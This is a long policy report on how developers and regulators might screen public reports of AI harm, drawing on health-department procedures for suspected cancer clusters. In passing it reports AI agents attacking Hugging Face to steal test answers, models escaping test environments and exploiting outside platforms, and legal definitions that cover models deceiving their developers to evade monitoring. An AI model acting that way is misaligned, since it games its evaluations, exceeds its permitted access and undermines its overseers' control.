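# Screening public reports of AI harm before investigation: what can be learned from how health departments handle suspected cancer clusters

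## How health departments screen suspected cancer clusters, and why

People in the United States who think that too many of their neighbors have cancer can report it to their state or local health department. A staff member first talks to the resident, looks up how many cancers doctors have diagnosed in the area, and compares the result with written criteria. The department considers paying for a study of causes only if the report passes these checks. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the authorities that regulate them, face a similar task. Users report that a system harmed them, and somebody has to decide which reports to pursue, because a full inquiry into every one would cost more than anyone will spend. Health departments have been doing this for more than thirty years and work from published guidelines.

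In what follows, a *report* is one submission by one person who says that something harmful happened; health departments call it an inquiry. An *event* is what the person says happened, so ten reports may concern one event. *Preliminary review* consists of the checks that take little work, made after a report arrives, and the decision whether to open an *investigation*, which looks for causes and takes much more work.

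### What a cluster is, and why most suspected ones are not

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, publishes the current federal guidelines, *Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns* (Foster, Lavery and colleagues, 2022). They define a cancer cluster as more cases than expected of the same cancer, or of cancers with related causes, within a group of people, in one area, over a set period. The expected number is the number normally seen in a similar population. Health departments need to choose the area and period carefully, because moving a boundary by a few streets can create or hide a cluster.

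In 1990, CDC defined a cluster more loosely, as any unusual grouping of health events, "real or perceived", that someone had reported to a health agency (Goodman, LaKind, Fagliano and colleagues, 2014, *Cancer Cluster Investigations*). A perceived grouping therefore counted as a cluster once someone reported it. Because the later definition makes a cluster a numerical claim about a population, a health department can now find that the claim is false.

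A suspected cancer cluster is usually a false alarm, mainly because cancer is common. The American Cancer Society, in *Cancer Clusters and Patterns of Cancer Cases* (2026), reports more than 2 million diagnoses a year in the United States and a lifetime risk of one in three. Michael Thun and Thomas Sinks (2004), in *Understanding Cancer Clusters*, calculated that a city of 100,000 people with the national mix of ages would have 473 new cases and 200 deaths every year. At that rate, a resident counting cases in a neighborhood of 1,000 people would find nearly five new ones a year and about 47 in a decade, even with no local hazard.

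Cancer is also many diseases with different causes, so a breast cancer, a lung cancer and a brain tumor on the same street are seldom a reason to suspect one source. Many reports are even less specific. For *Public Requests for Cancer Cluster Investigations*, Craig Trumbo (2000) surveyed state health departments about the year 1997 and obtained details of 428 requests. Thirty percent concerned only "various cancers", and 40% named no suspected hazard.

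Another consideration is latency, the time between an exposure and the first signs of disease, which runs to years or decades for most adult cancers. Mesothelioma, a tumor of the lining of the lung that asbestos causes, often kills 30 years or more after the first exposure, and Foster and colleagues put its minimum latency at about 11 years. Someone who moved to a town five years ago and now has mesothelioma did not get it from an exposure there. Childhood cancers develop faster, but children move too. In a California study of 380 children with leukemia, about 65% had changed address between birth and diagnosis. Latency can also hide real clusters. The people whom a factory exposed in the 1990s may have moved away before they fell ill, leaving no visible excess of cases in the area for residents to report.

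Chance alone can produce a cluster. Suppose a state has 1,000 neighborhoods, each expected to have five cases of a certain cancer in ten years, and none has a local cause of it. Random variation (a Poisson distribution with a mean of five) will give about 32 of those neighborhoods ten or more cases, at least double the expected number. The calls to the health department will come from those 32. Thun and Sinks compare this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a wall at random and then draws a bull's-eye around a group of holes. The residents' concern is reasonable, because their cases are real and they can't see the figures for the other 968 neighborhoods, as a health department with statewide data can.

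### The three phases

Foster and colleagues divide the work into three phases, which each state can adapt to its own staff and budget.

In Phase 1, an official talks with the resident and records on a form which cancers the resident knows of, the number of cases, the patients' ages at diagnosis, the area and years in question, how the resident heard of the cases, and any hazard the resident suspects. The official also logs the call so that the department can tell whether anyone has raised the same area or cancer before. Most reports go no further. Thun and Sinks estimated that officials can settle about three quarters of reports by telephone if they respond promptly and with some tact. Officials often find that the cancers have no known connection with each other, that some of the illnesses were not cancer, or that the patients were diagnosed before they moved to the area.

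In Phase 2 the department examines data from the state cancer registry, a record of all diagnosed cancers that every state keeps independently of any complaint. A resident's list of patients or map of their houses can help officials decide which cancers and years to look at, but they confirm the cases in the registry. Privacy law bars them from telling the resident which people on the list have cancer. They then compare the observed number of cases with the expected number (the ratio of the two is the standardized incidence ratio, or SIR), review what is known about contamination nearby, and fill in a form with ten criteria. If every answer is no, the department sends the resident a written summary and keeps the area under routine watch. Phases 1 and 2 together are the preliminary review.

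Phase 3 is the study itself. The department first considers whether a study could answer anything, given the number of cases needed to detect a difference, the available data on past exposure, and its staff and money. If so, it picks a design. One common choice is a case-control study, which compares the past exposures of people who have the cancer with those of people who do not. Following a healthy population over time gives stronger evidence but can take 10 to 20 years or longer.

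The order of these steps predates the current guidelines. The 1990 guidelines covered all noninfectious conditions, including injuries and birth defects. *The Status of Cancer Cluster Activities at CDC* (CDC, 2006) lists their four stages: an initial response, an assessment, a feasibility study and an epidemiologic investigation. *Investigating Suspected Cancer Clusters and Responding to Community Concerns* (Abrams, Anderson and colleagues, 2013) narrowed the guidelines to cancer and kept the four steps. In 2016 Congress passed Trevor's Law, a provision of a chemical safety act that calls for periodic updates to the guidelines. CDC received funding for an update in 2019 and published it in 2022. The new version merged the feasibility study and the investigation into a single phase. It also covers "unusual patterns of cancer", which don't meet the definition of a cluster but may deserve a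 further look when there is a plausible hazard nearby.

This procedure applies only to suspected clusters in places where people live. The 2013 and 2022 guidelines both exclude workplace clusters. Abrams and colleagues explain that the population at risk in a workplace is clearly defined and that such cases call for other methods and other agencies. The National Cancer Institute's fact sheet *Cancer Clusters* notes that employees and employers can report their suspicions to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. According to the American Cancer Society, when a true cluster is traced to a shared exposure, the exposure is most often in a workplace. The residential procedure therefore covers the setting where an investigation is less likely to find a cause, which is a large part of the reason to screen first.

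CDC offers states technical help with difficult reports, and Foster and colleagues list the federal units to ask. It is unclear how much capacity CDC has to provide this help since the federal staff cuts of 2025, so a state that plans to rely on it should find out before it needs it.

### How many reports there are

State and territorial health departments typically receive few inquiries about suspected cancer clusters each year. CDC's *Results from a State and Territorial Survey* covers all 50 states, the District of Columbia and two territories, which responded between November 2020 and February 2021. These agencies received an average of around nine inquiries each in 2019, with a range of 1 to 62. For a typical year between 2013 and 2019, 53% estimated that they received one to five inquiries, 23% six to ten, and 15% 11 to 25. CDC reports that 9% received more than 25, but that figure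 probably includes two agencies that did not know their number. Without those two, it is 6%.

Two thirds of the agencies had only one to three people who routinely answered inquiries, and most of those people spent less than a tenth of their working time on it. Agencies are much less likely to take the steps that require more resources. Of the 53 agencies, 48 almost always respond and 41 almost always offer some education about cancer, but only 23 almost always analyze registry data. Forty almost never run a case-control study, which on CDC's scale means in fewer than 5% of inquiries. For an agency with nine inquiries a year, that is less than one study every two years. Some agencies suggested that CDC drop the last two of the four steps from 2013 unless more money became available.

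These figures fit poorly with the often repeated claim that state health departments hear of more than 1,000 suspected clusters a year. Nine inquiries at each of 53 agencies makes about 480. The 2022 federal guidelines by Foster and colleagues, which also include results from the survey, credit the larger figure to the American Cancer Society. An older version of the society's page *Cancer Clusters* put the number at about 1,000, but the revised page omits it. Foster and colleagues also cite an article by Thun and Sinks in the society's journal, which relied on three surveys of the states. Those surveys found 1,300 to 1,650 requests in 1989, about 1,900 in 1996 (from 41 departments), and about 1,100 in 1997. Trumbo's 1997 survey counted 1,024 requests and added an estimate for five states that could not supply a number. Abrams and colleagues cite the same survey for their own "approximately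 1,000". The figure in the 2022 guidelines therefore describes the 1990s.

The two surveys are not enough to show that reports have halved since then. In Trumbo's survey the mean was 22 requests per state and the median was nine, which suggests that a few states supplied much of the total; Trumbo singled out California for its "undue influence". The surveys also used different wording, "requests for investigation" in 1997 and "inquiries about excess cancer" in 2020. In CDC's survey, 64% of the agencies had a system for logging inquiries, so some of the answers are presumably guesses. Some inquiries also go to CDC instead of a state. It handled 405 between May 2002 and January 2004.

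For designing a screening procedure, the number of inquiries each department receives matters far more than the national total. Even in 1996, the year with the highest count, 41 departments recorded 1,900 inquiries, an average of 46 each, or less than one a week. In 2019, the busiest agency received a little more than one a week, and the average agency received about one every six weeks.

An official who gets one report every six weeks can call the resident back, ask what the claim is based on, and write a letter explaining the outcome. The official can also check the claim without judging whether the resident is trustworthy, because the cancer registry lists the cases and the census gives the size of the population. A developer with a widely used AI system may get more reports in a day than a state health department gets in a decade, and it usually has no registry that records cases regardless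 of whether anyone complains. Anyone adapting the health departments' procedure therefore needs to work out how far each step depends on having few reports and good records, and what a developer or regulator with neither could do instead.

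## Where reports of AI harm arrive and which of them the law covers

The health department is the one obvious place to report a suspected cancer cluster, but someone harmed by an AI system could report it to the company that runs the system, a consumer-protection agency, a public database of AI incidents or, in California, a state portal. The organizations that receive these reports have very different powers. Laws that require companies to report AI incidents cover only a small part of what people might report to any of them.

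### The company

Most people probably complain to the company whose product they were using. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products of all kinds. They reported the problem to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time, and to a government agency only 10% of the time. An AI service provider is often also the model's developer, but if an airline's booking assistant runs on another company's model, a passenger will complain to the airline, and the model's developer may never hear of it.

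The company's support or safety staff can do more with a report than any outsider, because they can read the conversation if the company has kept it, look for similar ones, and change the system. But they are judging their own employer's product, and they depend on the form asking the right questions. Wei and Heim found that some developers had no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms did not always capture what harm had occurred. China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems since 2023.

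Automated monitoring cannot replace these reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share is probably higher for harms that happen after the user closes the app, such as the results of bad advice, because the company's software cannot detect them.

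Even a very low reporting rate creates a lot of work. If a chatbot has 100 million users a week and one in 100,000 of them reports a harm, the company gets 1,000 reports a week. At 15 minutes each, reading them takes 250 hours, the work of more than six full-time staff, before anyone has checked a claim. If the users behave like the consumers in the poll, about 120 complaints a week also reach government agencies. By comparison, the average state health department had nine cancer inquiries in all of 2019. The rate of one in 100,000 is only an assumption, so a company planning a review should start by counting what its own channels receive over a few weeks.

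### Consumer-protection agencies

In the United States, people can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, or to their state's attorney general. The FTC adds complaints to a database that law-enforcement agencies around the country can search for patterns and evidence, but it does not resolve individual complaints. Millions of complaints arrive each year about every kind of consumer problem, so any count of AI complaints depends on how someone searches the text. A search for "ChatGPT" would miss a complaint from a customer who wrote only that a bank's "online assistant" had given the wrong fee.

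These offices can force a company to hand over records, which no database editor can do. In September 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its security, a day after reports that the FTC was likely to escalate its own probe of OpenAI and other developers. Bonta sued OpenAI in November. He blames a lack of safeguards for the attack, according to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*.

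That case started with an event that OpenAI and outside investigators had already made public. It shows the powers of an attorney general's office, but it is poor evidence of what happens to an ordinary complaint, which no one has investigated yet and which may not describe anything illegal.

### Public databases, and what counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors filter them before publication. The AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection, also takes public submissions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor that searches news reports instead. Harms that no journalist has covered are unlikely to appear in the OECD's figures, and a rise in those figures may mean only that the press is writing more about AI.

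An entry in a database makes the event public but does little else for the person harmed. The editors cannot demand a company's records or order it to change anything. Wei and Heim add that these databases lack industry backing and often lack the details engineers would need to prevent a repeat. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society groups. A developer can still use the databases to check whether other companies' products have failed in the same way.

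The databases also disagree about what an AI incident is, mainly about whether anyone must have been hurt. The AI Incident Database accepts an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The OECD requires actual harm. Under its definition, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

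- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Suppose a chatbot tells a man to take twice the safe dose of a medicine. If he notices the mistake and takes the right dose, the event is a near miss, which the AI Incident Database would accept but the OECD's definition excludes. If he takes the double dose and spends two nights in hospital, the event meets both definitions. It might also be a "serious incident" under European law, depending on how badly he was hurt and what kind of system it was. Under California law, it would not be a "critical safety incident" even if the same advice put a hundred people in hospital.

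### What companies must report in Europe

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

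Article 73 of the Act requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to notify the national authority that supervises such products. Providers do not have to report near misses. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for everything else. Within these limits, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and it may send an incomplete report first. A company that takes three weeks to read user reports would therefore struggle to meet a ten-day deadline.

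Article 73 applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or assess credit. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. Article 73 should therefore have little or no practical effect before then. Since August 2025, a separate provision, Article 55, has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

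Article 85 lets any person or organization complain to the supervising authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but it decides its own procedure for handling complaints. Harm alone is not sufficient grounds, so the man who took the double dose would need grounds to think that the company had broken a particular rule. Fewer rules apply while the postponement lasts.

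### What companies must report in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law does not define "discovering", so the 15 days could begin when a user's message arrives or when an employee reads it.

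Any of four events is a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk".
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

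A catastrophic risk has to meet two conditions. It must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Bad medical advice is not on this list, so it would not qualify even if it harmed a hundred hospital patients.

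A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report, and only the attorney general can bring the case.

The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of the definition. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local, that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, essentially to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test the company had set them. Although the attack led to a subpoena and a lawsuit, an official from Cal OES told a state hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The Institute for Law & AI agrees that three of the four categories do not apply, and doubts that the attack meets every element of the fourth, on deception.

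New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at death or serious injury to 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the signing in December 2025, she said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. The Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

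In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand California's incident reporting rules, citing dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The recommendations are not yet law.

### How California treats a report from the public

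SB 53 also requires Cal OES to take reports from the public. The office's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where members of the public and developers can report critical safety incidents in confidence. The page has no information on how many reports have arrived or how staff sort them.

The law requires the portal to ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the event is a critical safety incident, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. These questions suit a developer, but few members of the public could explain how an event meets the definition, and hardly any could know how a company was using its models internally. People with lesser harms, like the man with the double dose, have no reason to use the portal.

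Under SB 53, Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public, so it could legally leave every public report unread. The law contains no criteria for choosing which public reports to read, no deadline for reading them and no duty to reply. A health department that follows the federal guidelines has a form with ten criteria for the equivalent decision.

Outsiders will struggle to see how Cal OES uses this freedom, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required reports, shows no filing so far. The summary can omit public reports that nobody reviewed. An office in this position should count reports as they arrive and publish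 that number next to the number it reviewed.

The law is even less specific about how developers handle messages from users. When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a way for people to contact it, but it does not have to read the messages, count them or tell anyone how many it received.

California has not yet settled how to sort reports of AI harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to triage information about AI incidents among the choices the state has to make at the start. Like SB 53, the European and New York laws give most of their detail to what companies must report. Older industries offer more help with designing a review of public complaints.

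### What other industries do with reports

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system along seven dimensions, which can also be used to compare a cancer inquiry with a public report under SB 53.

| Dimension | Cancer inquiry to a health department | Public report under SB 53 |
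|---|---|---|
| Policy goal (learning or accountability) | Learning whether there is an excess and a local cause | Mainly learning; penalties are for developers that break the law's own rules |
| Who reports, and to whom | Residents, to a state or local health department | Anyone, to Cal OES |
| Type of incident (safety, security or rights) | Safety | Safety, and some security |
| How far the risk has materialized | Diagnosed illness | Mostly grave harm, plus deception by a model before any harm |
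| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary for the public, mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | The official knows who called | Confidential |
| Action after the report | Registry check, written answer, occasionally a study | Review if the office chooses; it may pass the report to other authorities |

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who fear a penalty will not volunteer their mistakes. US aviation solved this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator, with some exceptions, cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year, so a voluntary channel can handle large numbers. Railroads copied the system, but only 23 of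 about 800 companies joined.

Unlike pilots reporting their own mistakes, people harmed by a chatbot don't need immunity, and they usually want something done. In the nine industries, regulators generally run the channels that take reports from the public. Wei and Heim cite evidence that these channels improve product safety, especially if the regulator can act on the reports. This favors sending the public's complaints to an office with enforcement powers and keeping them separate from any channel where developers are supposed to volunteer their own near misses.

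Anonymity encourages people to report but makes it difficult or impossible to ask them follow-up questions. This matters more for AI than for cancer because a health department can look up cases in the cancer registry without the caller's help, while an office reviewing an AI complaint may need the user to find the conversation. For most complaints, it is better to keep the person's identity confidential but have a way to contact them.

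An office also has to decide how serious an event must be to qualify. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI is similar, a channel that accepts near misses will receive mostly near misses. Those are useful for learning, but Wei and Heim warn that ordinary product complaints can overwhelm a system that accepts everything. Narrow definitions also create problems, because companies exploit the exceptions. Some states did not require companies to report a data breach if the data was encrypted, and companies then did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

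Companies and the public tend to report different events, and the public's share of reports depends on what companies have to report. By one estimate, manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the Food and Drug Administration's system for drugs and medical devices. In California, SB 53 requires AI developers to report only critical safety incidents, so the state has to learn about lesser harms from complaints, lawsuits and the press.

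The person reporting should not have to know which agency is responsible. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of events as different as chemical spills and railroad accidents, and passes each one to the right agency. Cybersecurity has no such arrangement. There, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other, and Wei and Heim conclude that this makes the data hard to combine. In the United States, reporting an AI harm is more like reporting a cybersecurity incident. The man with the double dose could reasonably write to the developer, the FTC, the attorney general or the Food and Drug Administration. If ten people with the same complaint choose differently, each office may receive only two or three of the complaints.

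## Recording a report and grouping it with others like it

Complaints about the same chatbot error are useful together only if staff recorded enough detail to show that they concern the same error. Health departments record cancer inquiries on a standard form, and most of its questions have a counterpart for AI.

### The cancer intake form

CDC's *Phased Approach to Respond to Community Inquiries* lists the fields of the federal form, starting with the caller's name, address, email, phone number, time at the current address, and organization, if any. The official needs the contact details to ask more questions and send an answer. CDC tells officials to grant anonymity to anyone who requests it, but to explain that being unable to call back might hinder the work. If the caller is also a patient, the time at the current address gives a quick check on latency, the delay between exposure and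 cancer. If five callers name the same residents' association, they may all be reporting the same concern.

The next fields record the types of cancer, the number of cases of each, and the age at diagnosis. The official can use the types and numbers to judge whether the cases might share a cause and which diagnoses to look up in the registry. Callers often get the type wrong. They may not know whether a tumor started in an organ or spread there, so a breast cancer that has spread to the liver may be recorded as liver cancer. They also seldom know of every case. Age at diagnosis matters because three colon cancers are much more unusual among people in their twenties than among people in their seventies.

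The area and the period determine which cases and residents the department later includes in its comparison. If a caller says only "around here, lately", the department can't tell who to include.

The form also has a field for how the caller learned of the cases. Someone who went door to door will have a different list from someone who read a post online, and several reports may come from the same post. The last fields cover any suspected hazard, when people might have been exposed to it, and other risks such as occupation or family history. The official can use these to check whether the hazard is a known cause of those cancers. Sometimes the caller is worried about the hazard more than the cases. In Arkansas, staff pass reports of contamination without a suspected cluster to the department's environmental epidemiologists, according to Ramirez Aguilar in *Guidelines for Examining Unusual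 Patterns of Chronic Disease and Environmental Concerns*.

The department's log of inquiries is most useful when related reports arrive years apart. Suppose three residents of one town call in 2021, 2023 and 2026, and each knows of two people with brain tumors. Each call alone is weak evidence, but an official who finds all three in the log can compare the patients' ages and diagnosis dates to learn whether the town has six cases or the same two reported three times. Arkansas keeps every form permanently, including those from closed inquiries, and searches the log again before designing a study.

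### Deciding which cases count

Oregon used a longer form. In *Cancer Clusters: Common Cause or Chance?* (2000), the Oregon Health Division said it asked callers to complete one form for each patient, giving the patient's address, time in the community, diagnosis, doctor, and smoking and job history. It reported that filling in the forms often persuaded people that there was no cluster. This is plausible, since a caller who writes down four different cancers and two patients who had just moved to the area can see without being told that a shared cause is unlikely. But the division gave no figures, and some callers may have given up on the form. An office that wants to use a form this way should contact a sample of the people who never return it to find out why.

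Once they had the forms, Oregon's staff wrote a case definition, a rule for which cases to count. It has four parts: the type of cancer, the place, the time period and the group of people. "Leukemia diagnosed between 2010 and 2019 in children under 15 living in the county" is a case definition. Staff use it to drop reported cases that don't fit and to look for unreported cases that do. They should not draw the boundaries to fit the cases they already know about, because that would repeat the Texas sharpshooter's mistake.

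An AI developer can write a definition with the same parts. For the man whose chatbot told him to take a double dose, it might be:

- **What:** the chatbot recommended more than the maximum dose on the label, and someone took it
- **Where:** the company's own app, excluding other companies' products that run on the same model
- **When:** from the release of the current model version on March 1 to June 30
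- **Who:** adults asking about their own medicine

Staff can now search the company's stored conversations for answers that fit the first part of the definition but drew no complaint. The definition also makes clear some choices that a vague phrase like "bad medical advice" would hide. It excludes a woman who asked on her husband's behalf, which is probably a mistake. It also excludes people who noticed the error in time, so the company needs a separate count if it wants to learn from near misses.

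### An intake form for AI harm

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that developers, companies that use AI, and members of the public would all use to report AI incidents to an outside body. The table shows this template next to a shorter list of questions for users.

| Question for the user | What staff can do with the answer | Closest field in the template by Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
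| Which app did you use? | Look up the model version | Model name and version, both required |
| On what date, and at about what time? | Find the conversation and compare the date with software updates | Start, detection and end dates, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
| What did you ask, and what did it answer? | Identify the fault and find similar reports | What the system did or failed to do; no field for the user's message |
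| What happened afterward, and to whom? | Separate harm from near misses and judge how serious it was | People affected, types of harm, numbers affected, economic damage |
| May we open this conversation? | Check the report | None |
| Did this happen to you? If not, how do you know of it? | Spot reports that share a source | The reporter's role |
| How can we reach you? | Ask a follow-up question and reply | Name required, contact details optional |

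Some features of the template are worth copying. People can mark a date as a guess and add to a report later under the same number. The template also separates what the system did from what caused it, which keeps a user's theory about the cause out of the description. But the man with the double dose would have to give a model version he has probably never seen and describe the suspected causes, with no obvious place to paste the answer that misled him. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little work on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report.

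The most important addition is permission to open the conversation, because it does part of the job that the registry does for cancer. The request should cover one conversation and explain who will read it, since people tell chatbots a great deal besides what went wrong. The request should be on the first form, because if a company deletes conversations after 30 days and its staff first write back in week five, the evidence will be gone. A form inside the app could let people who want to stay anonymous attach the conversation without giving a name.

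Long forms burden both the staff who take reports and the people who make them. According to a note on the cancer form reproduced in the Arkansas protocol, completing it takes two hours on average, including time to look things up. At that rate, a company that took 1,000 reports a week by telephone would need 50 full-time staff for the calls alone. The burden on the person reporting matters more. Someone whose brother attempted suicide after talking to a chatbot should not have to estimate "economic damage" before anyone will read the report. Long forms probably deter people who are ill, grieving or short of time, and their reports may be the most serious.

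Under the New Jersey Department of Health's *Cancer Cluster Response Protocol* (2017), staff complete a short form at the first call and ask for details of each patient, such as past addresses and smoking, only if the numbers, types or ages look unusual. An AI company can make its first form even shorter, because a report button inside the conversation can record the app, version and time automatically. The user then only has to describe the harm, give permission and leave a contact address. The drawback of asking in two stages is that some people will never answer the second set of questions.

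### The 2025 surge in reports to NCMEC

A form can also be too vague. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Companies must report any they become aware of, and they file more than 99% of the reports. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 1.5 million in 2025.

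More than 1.1 million of these came from Amazon, which had scanned images and videos from the public web before training its models on them. The reports contained nothing about a victim or an offender that the police could act on. Human reviewers at Amazon later found that 99.6% of them were false positives, and the company retracted all but 4,376. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives a newer 2025 total of more than 400,000, presumably without the retracted reports. More than 200,000 of those have too little information to tell how anyone used AI. About 1.3 million of the original 1.5 million reports therefore lacked either usable leads or an explanation of how AI was involved.

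The form made this worse. It had a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI", as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026). NCMEC's instructions reserved the box for files that companies believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for other things, including known images of real children in training data. In July 2025 *The New York Times* described 485,000 AI-related reports in six months as a flood of AI-generated images. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them and said that none involved AI-generated material, but the public did not learn this for six months. Companies also failed to flag most of the AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, they flagged about 11,000, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos.

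NCMEC replied to Pfefferkorn that any form is only as useful as the information companies put in it, and that Amazon had not even included the files. Amazon told Engadget it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports could not be acted on, because the data came from third parties. But Amazon has since supplied web addresses for the confirmed material, so it was evidently able to recover some of the missing detail.

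An intake form for AI harm should have separate boxes for the different roles AI can play, such as giving harmful advice, being used to hurt another person, or acting without permission. The office receiving the reports should also treat automated and human reports differently. A company that files by software can meet a minimum standard, so the office can send back reports that fall short. A distressed user may not be able to meet that standard and should get a follow-up question instead.

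### One event or a thousand

Cancer registries have a clear unit to count, the diagnosed cancer. Arkansas's registry receives records from hospitals, laboratories and clinics, and merges duplicates before counting cases. If several neighbors call about the same patient, they are reporting a single case. When one factory makes six people ill, each person is a separate case in the same cluster.

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of the same AI failure are one incident or many. An office can avoid choosing by counting reports, events and groups of events separately. If the man with the double dose, his wife and his doctor all write in, the office has three reports of one event. If a chatbot gives the same wrong dose in a thousand conversations and a thousand people take it, there are a thousand events, which belong in one group because they probably have one cause.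 The number of events is the better guide to how much harm the fault has done. The number of groups is closer to the number of investigations the company might need.

Publishing only the number of reports, or only the number of incidents, can mislead. In 2024 NCMEC began letting large platforms "bundle" reports about a single viral event, such as a meme that thousands of users had shared. Souras told a House committee that only Meta used the feature. Total reports fell 43%, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline Report Says About Child Safety* gives the number of separate incidents in 2024 as 29.2 million. If each report in 2023 described one incident, incidents fell 19%, and bundling accounts for more than half of the drop in reports.

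The rule for grouping reports can matter as much as the decision to group them. Suppose a chatbot company receives 1,000 reports in a week. Of these, 140 are repeats, from the same person or from relatives describing the same conversation, which leaves 860 events. Another 260 are too vague to classify ("your app ruined my life"), so staff write back with a question. Of the remaining 600 events, 210 concern health advice, including 60 about doses above the maximum on the label. The company examines more closely any group with at least 20 events.

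| Events go in the same group if they share | Groups | Groups with 20 or more events | Where the 60 dosage events go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A topic, such as health | 8 | 8 | Into a group of 210 with all other health advice |
| An app, a type of wrong answer and a type of harm | 42 | 9 | Into one group of 60 |
| All of these, plus the medicine or other specific subject and the model version | 230 | 0 | Into 11 groups, the largest with 12 |

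Every group passes under the broad rule, and the dosage error is hard to see among 150 other health complaints. No group passes under the narrow rule, even though 60 people received the same kind of dangerous answer. The middle rule gives staff 42 groups to read and nine to examine closely. It won't always be the best rule, because if the error began with one model version, the narrow grouping would make that easier to see. Staff should store the app, version, subject and harm in separate fields so that they can regroup reports in a few minutes.

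The company also needs to match new reports with existing groups. A fault that produces five events a week will reach a threshold of 20 in four weeks if the groups stay open, but never if the company starts new groups each week. A report of a death should get attention even if it is the only report in its group.

### Sorting with language models

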